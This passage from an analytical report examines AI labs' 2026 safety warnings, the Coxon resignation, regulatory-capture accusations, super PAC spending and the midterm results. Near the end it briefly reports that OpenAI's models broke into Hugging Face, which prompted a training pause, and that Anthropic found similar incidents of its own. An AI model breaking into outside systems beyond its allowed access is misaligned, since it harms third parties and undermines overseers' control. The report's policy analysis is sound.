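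The terms of the proposals are more informative than their dates. Anthropic would support a temporary halt only if no competitor used it to get ahead, and few people expected that condition to be met soon. Calling for a pause on those terms therefore meant giving up very little. No pause followed, and the two companies went on releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

### The September 2026 alarm

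Several people issued warnings within a few days in September, and not all of them were speaking for their employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how the warnings built up. On Thursday 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. That Sunday, Pachocki wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern.

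On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned in a post on X. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, said both were "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause in development.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the post, although a company would normally distance itself from one like it. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

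Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, but this time members of Congress reacted quickly. Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, renewed a proposal for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails.

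Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections. In *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, Hale (2026) described lawmakers as desperate to set up guardrails before the vote.

The administration disagreed. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. On 14 September President Trump attacked fears about AI in a series of posts on Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as saying "I am the Hoax Buster" and calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world another hoax. Trump compared these fears to warnings about climate change. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also questioned the companies' motives, asking why AI bosses would ever want regulation. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there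 is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against dangerous AI.

Other Republicans were more specific about what the companies might gain. Cruz, who had called the risks frightening two weeks earlier, told Raw Story that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). His two statements are compatible, since a real danger can still be useful to a company. Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, said businesses used to ask him for regulation when they wanted less competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Budd had asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research, so his suspicion did not extend to government testers.

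Meanwhile, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and for independent tests of models before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News on 27 September, suggested that they might be doing so because of their political aims before the midterms and the money that they and their investors could make from selling shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the news agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety terms. The analysis also suggested that the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders, although Coxon probably did not want this.

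An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Its record supports this. Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that advanced AI needed oversight, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. This is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic began raising the danger only as the midterms approached, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the company wants rules that suit it, because a company could pursue that aim for years.

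OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because the company has to give something up. But Axios attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have given OpenAI good reason to stop and check its systems even if it cared only about its own liability.

The Associated Press analysis relied mainly on what the companies stood to gain and on outsiders' interpretations. It included no document or insider's account showing that anyone had chosen a date because of the elections. The known sequence of events suggests that at least some of the timing had more ordinary causes. Pachocki's essay came three days after a major launch, and Coxon decided when to resign.

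### What capture predicts

Marcus thinks the warnings are marketing. LeCun, Sacks and Cruz think the companies want rules that would shut out competitors, which would be regulatory capture. These accusations need different evidence, because marketing should be timed to share sales and launches, while a campaign for regulatory capture should be timed to legislation.

| | If a company wants capture | If its concern is sincere | The record to December 2026 |
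|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings peak while officials are writing rules | Warnings peak before decisions and after alarming results, and continue when no decision is near | Warnings came near decisions, but also after launches and incidents, and the companies had made similar ones since 2023 |
| Rules sought | Tests or licences that the company can easily pass and competitors cannot | Rules that restrict the company itself, including audits it does not control | Anthropic backed SB 53 but weakened SB 1047; OpenAI opposed SB 1047 |
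| Who bears the cost | Small companies and developers of open models | Mainly the largest developers | Both Californian bills put their main duties on large developers or very expensive models |

Timing is the weakest of these tests, because both explanations predict warnings just before a decision. Someone who sincerely feared a disaster would want legislators to hear about it before they voted. The date is informative only if the company stays silent when a warning would harm its interests.

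Both explanations also predict that a company would propose a pause only if its competitors paused too. A company that feared the technology might worry that if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead, while a company that wanted to protect its position would want everyone to stop while it was ahead.

Support for compulsory testing is also ambiguous. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small one, but many independent scientists also recommend outside tests. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of overlap in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because closed shops were good for illegal trade. A bootlegger's support for such a law does not show that the Baptists are insincere or that the law is bad.

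The rules that companies oppose are more revealing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI in September of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores was not neutral, since a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president had spent millions to defeat him in a primary. If he is right, OpenAI's lobbying counts against the capture theory, because a company hoping to burden its rivals with expensive audits would be expected to support the proposals. Opposing them fits better with the accusation that the warnings are public relations, or with a wish for oversight on the company's own terms. OpenAI representatives said in September that independent auditors should check the companies if the government would not regulate them, but companies can more easily accept auditors they invite than auditors required by law.

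Anthropic's record is mixed too. It supported a law that applied to itself, which counts in its favour. But it had asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, and on the day Coxon resigned the press revealed that it had refused a British government test of its newest model. Neither action proves capture, but they show that a company can want regulation in general and resist a particular form of it.

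*Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports critics' fears that the safety campaign would sideline American companies that favour open models. These fears deserve to be taken seriously, because the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it or monitor its users, and a rule that requires either could amount to a ban. Whether a law would have this effect depends on its text. A legislator worried about it could ask Anthropic or OpenAI which open models the company's preferred rule would prohibit and who would pay for the tests.

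The statements hardest to explain as capture or marketing came from employees. Coxon gave up a job and criticised both companies. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan, which a company would not want investors to read before a share sale. These are good reasons to think that at least some of the people giving the warnings believed them. But a speaker's sincerity or self-interest does not settle whether a claim is right, including Hubinger's figure of 10%, so a legislator still needs evidence checked by someone outside the company.

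METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. The review seems to have drawn no comparable accusation of electioneering, possibly because METR had no shares to sell. But a technical review also reached far fewer people than a viral resignation, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but say the wrong dangers get attention. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said in June that the real danger was already present in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. In September Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of human extinction drew attention away from existing risks, such as military systems that already kill people. She also said that the industry was more comfortable discussing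 unproven threats than data centres' environmental effects or uncontrolled hacking incidents.

The argument has two parts, one about the public and one about officials. The evidence on the public is fairly reassuring. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. This fits what happened in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, when voters who had just heard a great deal about extinction rejected data centres across the country.

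Officials are less able to deal with several worries at once. A committee can hold only so many hearings before an election, and a bill written to prevent catastrophes may do nothing about surveillance. Shoker's concern is more plausible for officials, although nobody has measured how much legislative time the September warnings took from other AI problems. The concern is also relevant to which findings an evaluator publishes. An evaluator that tests only for catastrophic abilities may give legislators a poor picture of the harm a model is already doing, however carefully it times its releases.

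### Campaign money on both sides

The companies and people issuing the warnings were also funding political campaigns, which made the warnings harder to treat as neutral. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

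Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the whole network at $140 million by August.

Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, had a nonprofit arm that said by the end of June it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given nothing beyond an initial $20 million. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post, that gift could legally pay only for education and public awareness. It could still help campaigning indirectly, because covering education leaves other donors' money free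 for campaigns.

OpenAI's chief scientist was asking for restraint while its president was funding candidates who favoured light regulation. The donation was Brockman's own, not the company's, but a sceptical voter would be unlikely to separate the two. Anthropic's donations were consistent with its warnings, though this also makes the company easier to portray as a political campaigner.

The largest contest was over Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together they accounted for nearly 30% of all AI super PAC spending on the 2026 races. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for the cause.

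After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in the bank.

Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Experiments on trust suggest that an expert loses credibility with the side that feels attacked, so this spending may have made bad news sound more partisan to Republicans, even when it came from an independent evaluator.

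### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The industry's biggest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

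Most Republicans in close races whom either network supported also lost, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In one Florida district, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, who won. A general swing to the Democrats explains these results at least as well as voters' opinions of AI safety.

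In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the writer Molly White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. But the count is a poor measure of how AI groups alone fared, because about $170 million of the two industries' money came from crypto, according to her later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (2026). The results are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because most of the more than 175 advertisements that researchers had catalogued by August did not discuss it.

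Polls give a more direct answer, though their results seem at first to conflict. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the same voters still listed AI companies and data centres among the industries Democrats should crack down on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in exit polls considered data centres a major factor, though not the most important one.

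The difference probably comes from the questions asked. Someone whose main concern was the cost of living would not name AI first, but might still consider a local data centre important. Local ballots are the clearest evidence of strong feeling because people voted on the subject itself. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 such contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

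None of this shows that the September warnings changed any votes. People were already objecting to data centres before Coxon resigned, because of electricity bills, water use and pollution. Persily thought that executives' public warnings had reinforced people's anxieties about AI, which is plausible. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% of Americans had fears and concerns about AI's growth, but a single poll taken after the resignation can't show how much the September warnings added to those concerns. Researchers would need to have asked similar people the same question before and after 8 September.

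Cygnal's 1% is useful to an evaluator deciding whether to hold a finding until after an election. If AI decided so few votes in a year when it was constantly in the news, a technical report on one model would be very unlikely to change a national result. Such a report could matter more in a close local race, or in a legislature where a few members are undecided.

### Whether the warnings changed a decision

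No public evidence shows that any of the four warnings changed a pending decision. California's Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, before the expert letters, and the governor vetoed the final version after he had the chance to read them. The debate may have contributed to SB 53, which came later, but nobody can separate the letters' influence from that of the rest of the campaign.

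In November 2025 governors and state legislators from both parties were already fighting the plan to override state AI laws. Even without Anthropic's report, their opposition and the Senate's lopsided vote in July can explain why House leaders dropped the plan from the defence bill. The slowdown papers of June 2026 did not lead to a slowdown. After the September alarm, many members of Congress called for new laws, but by early December Congress had passed none and Trump had become openly hostile to the idea.

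A warning can have effects that nobody records, such as making a legislator more willing to support a later bill or leading a company to privately delay a model. One would also expect this pattern from Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the September warnings made the problem more prominent but did not change who held the presidency.

The clearest changes in behaviour during this period followed specific information, which general warnings of catastrophe rarely provide. OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had described one. Wiener amended SB 1047 after Anthropic sent a list of the provisions it wanted changed. Companies made the first two decisions themselves, and a company asked for the third, so these cases are weak evidence of what would persuade a reluctant legislature.
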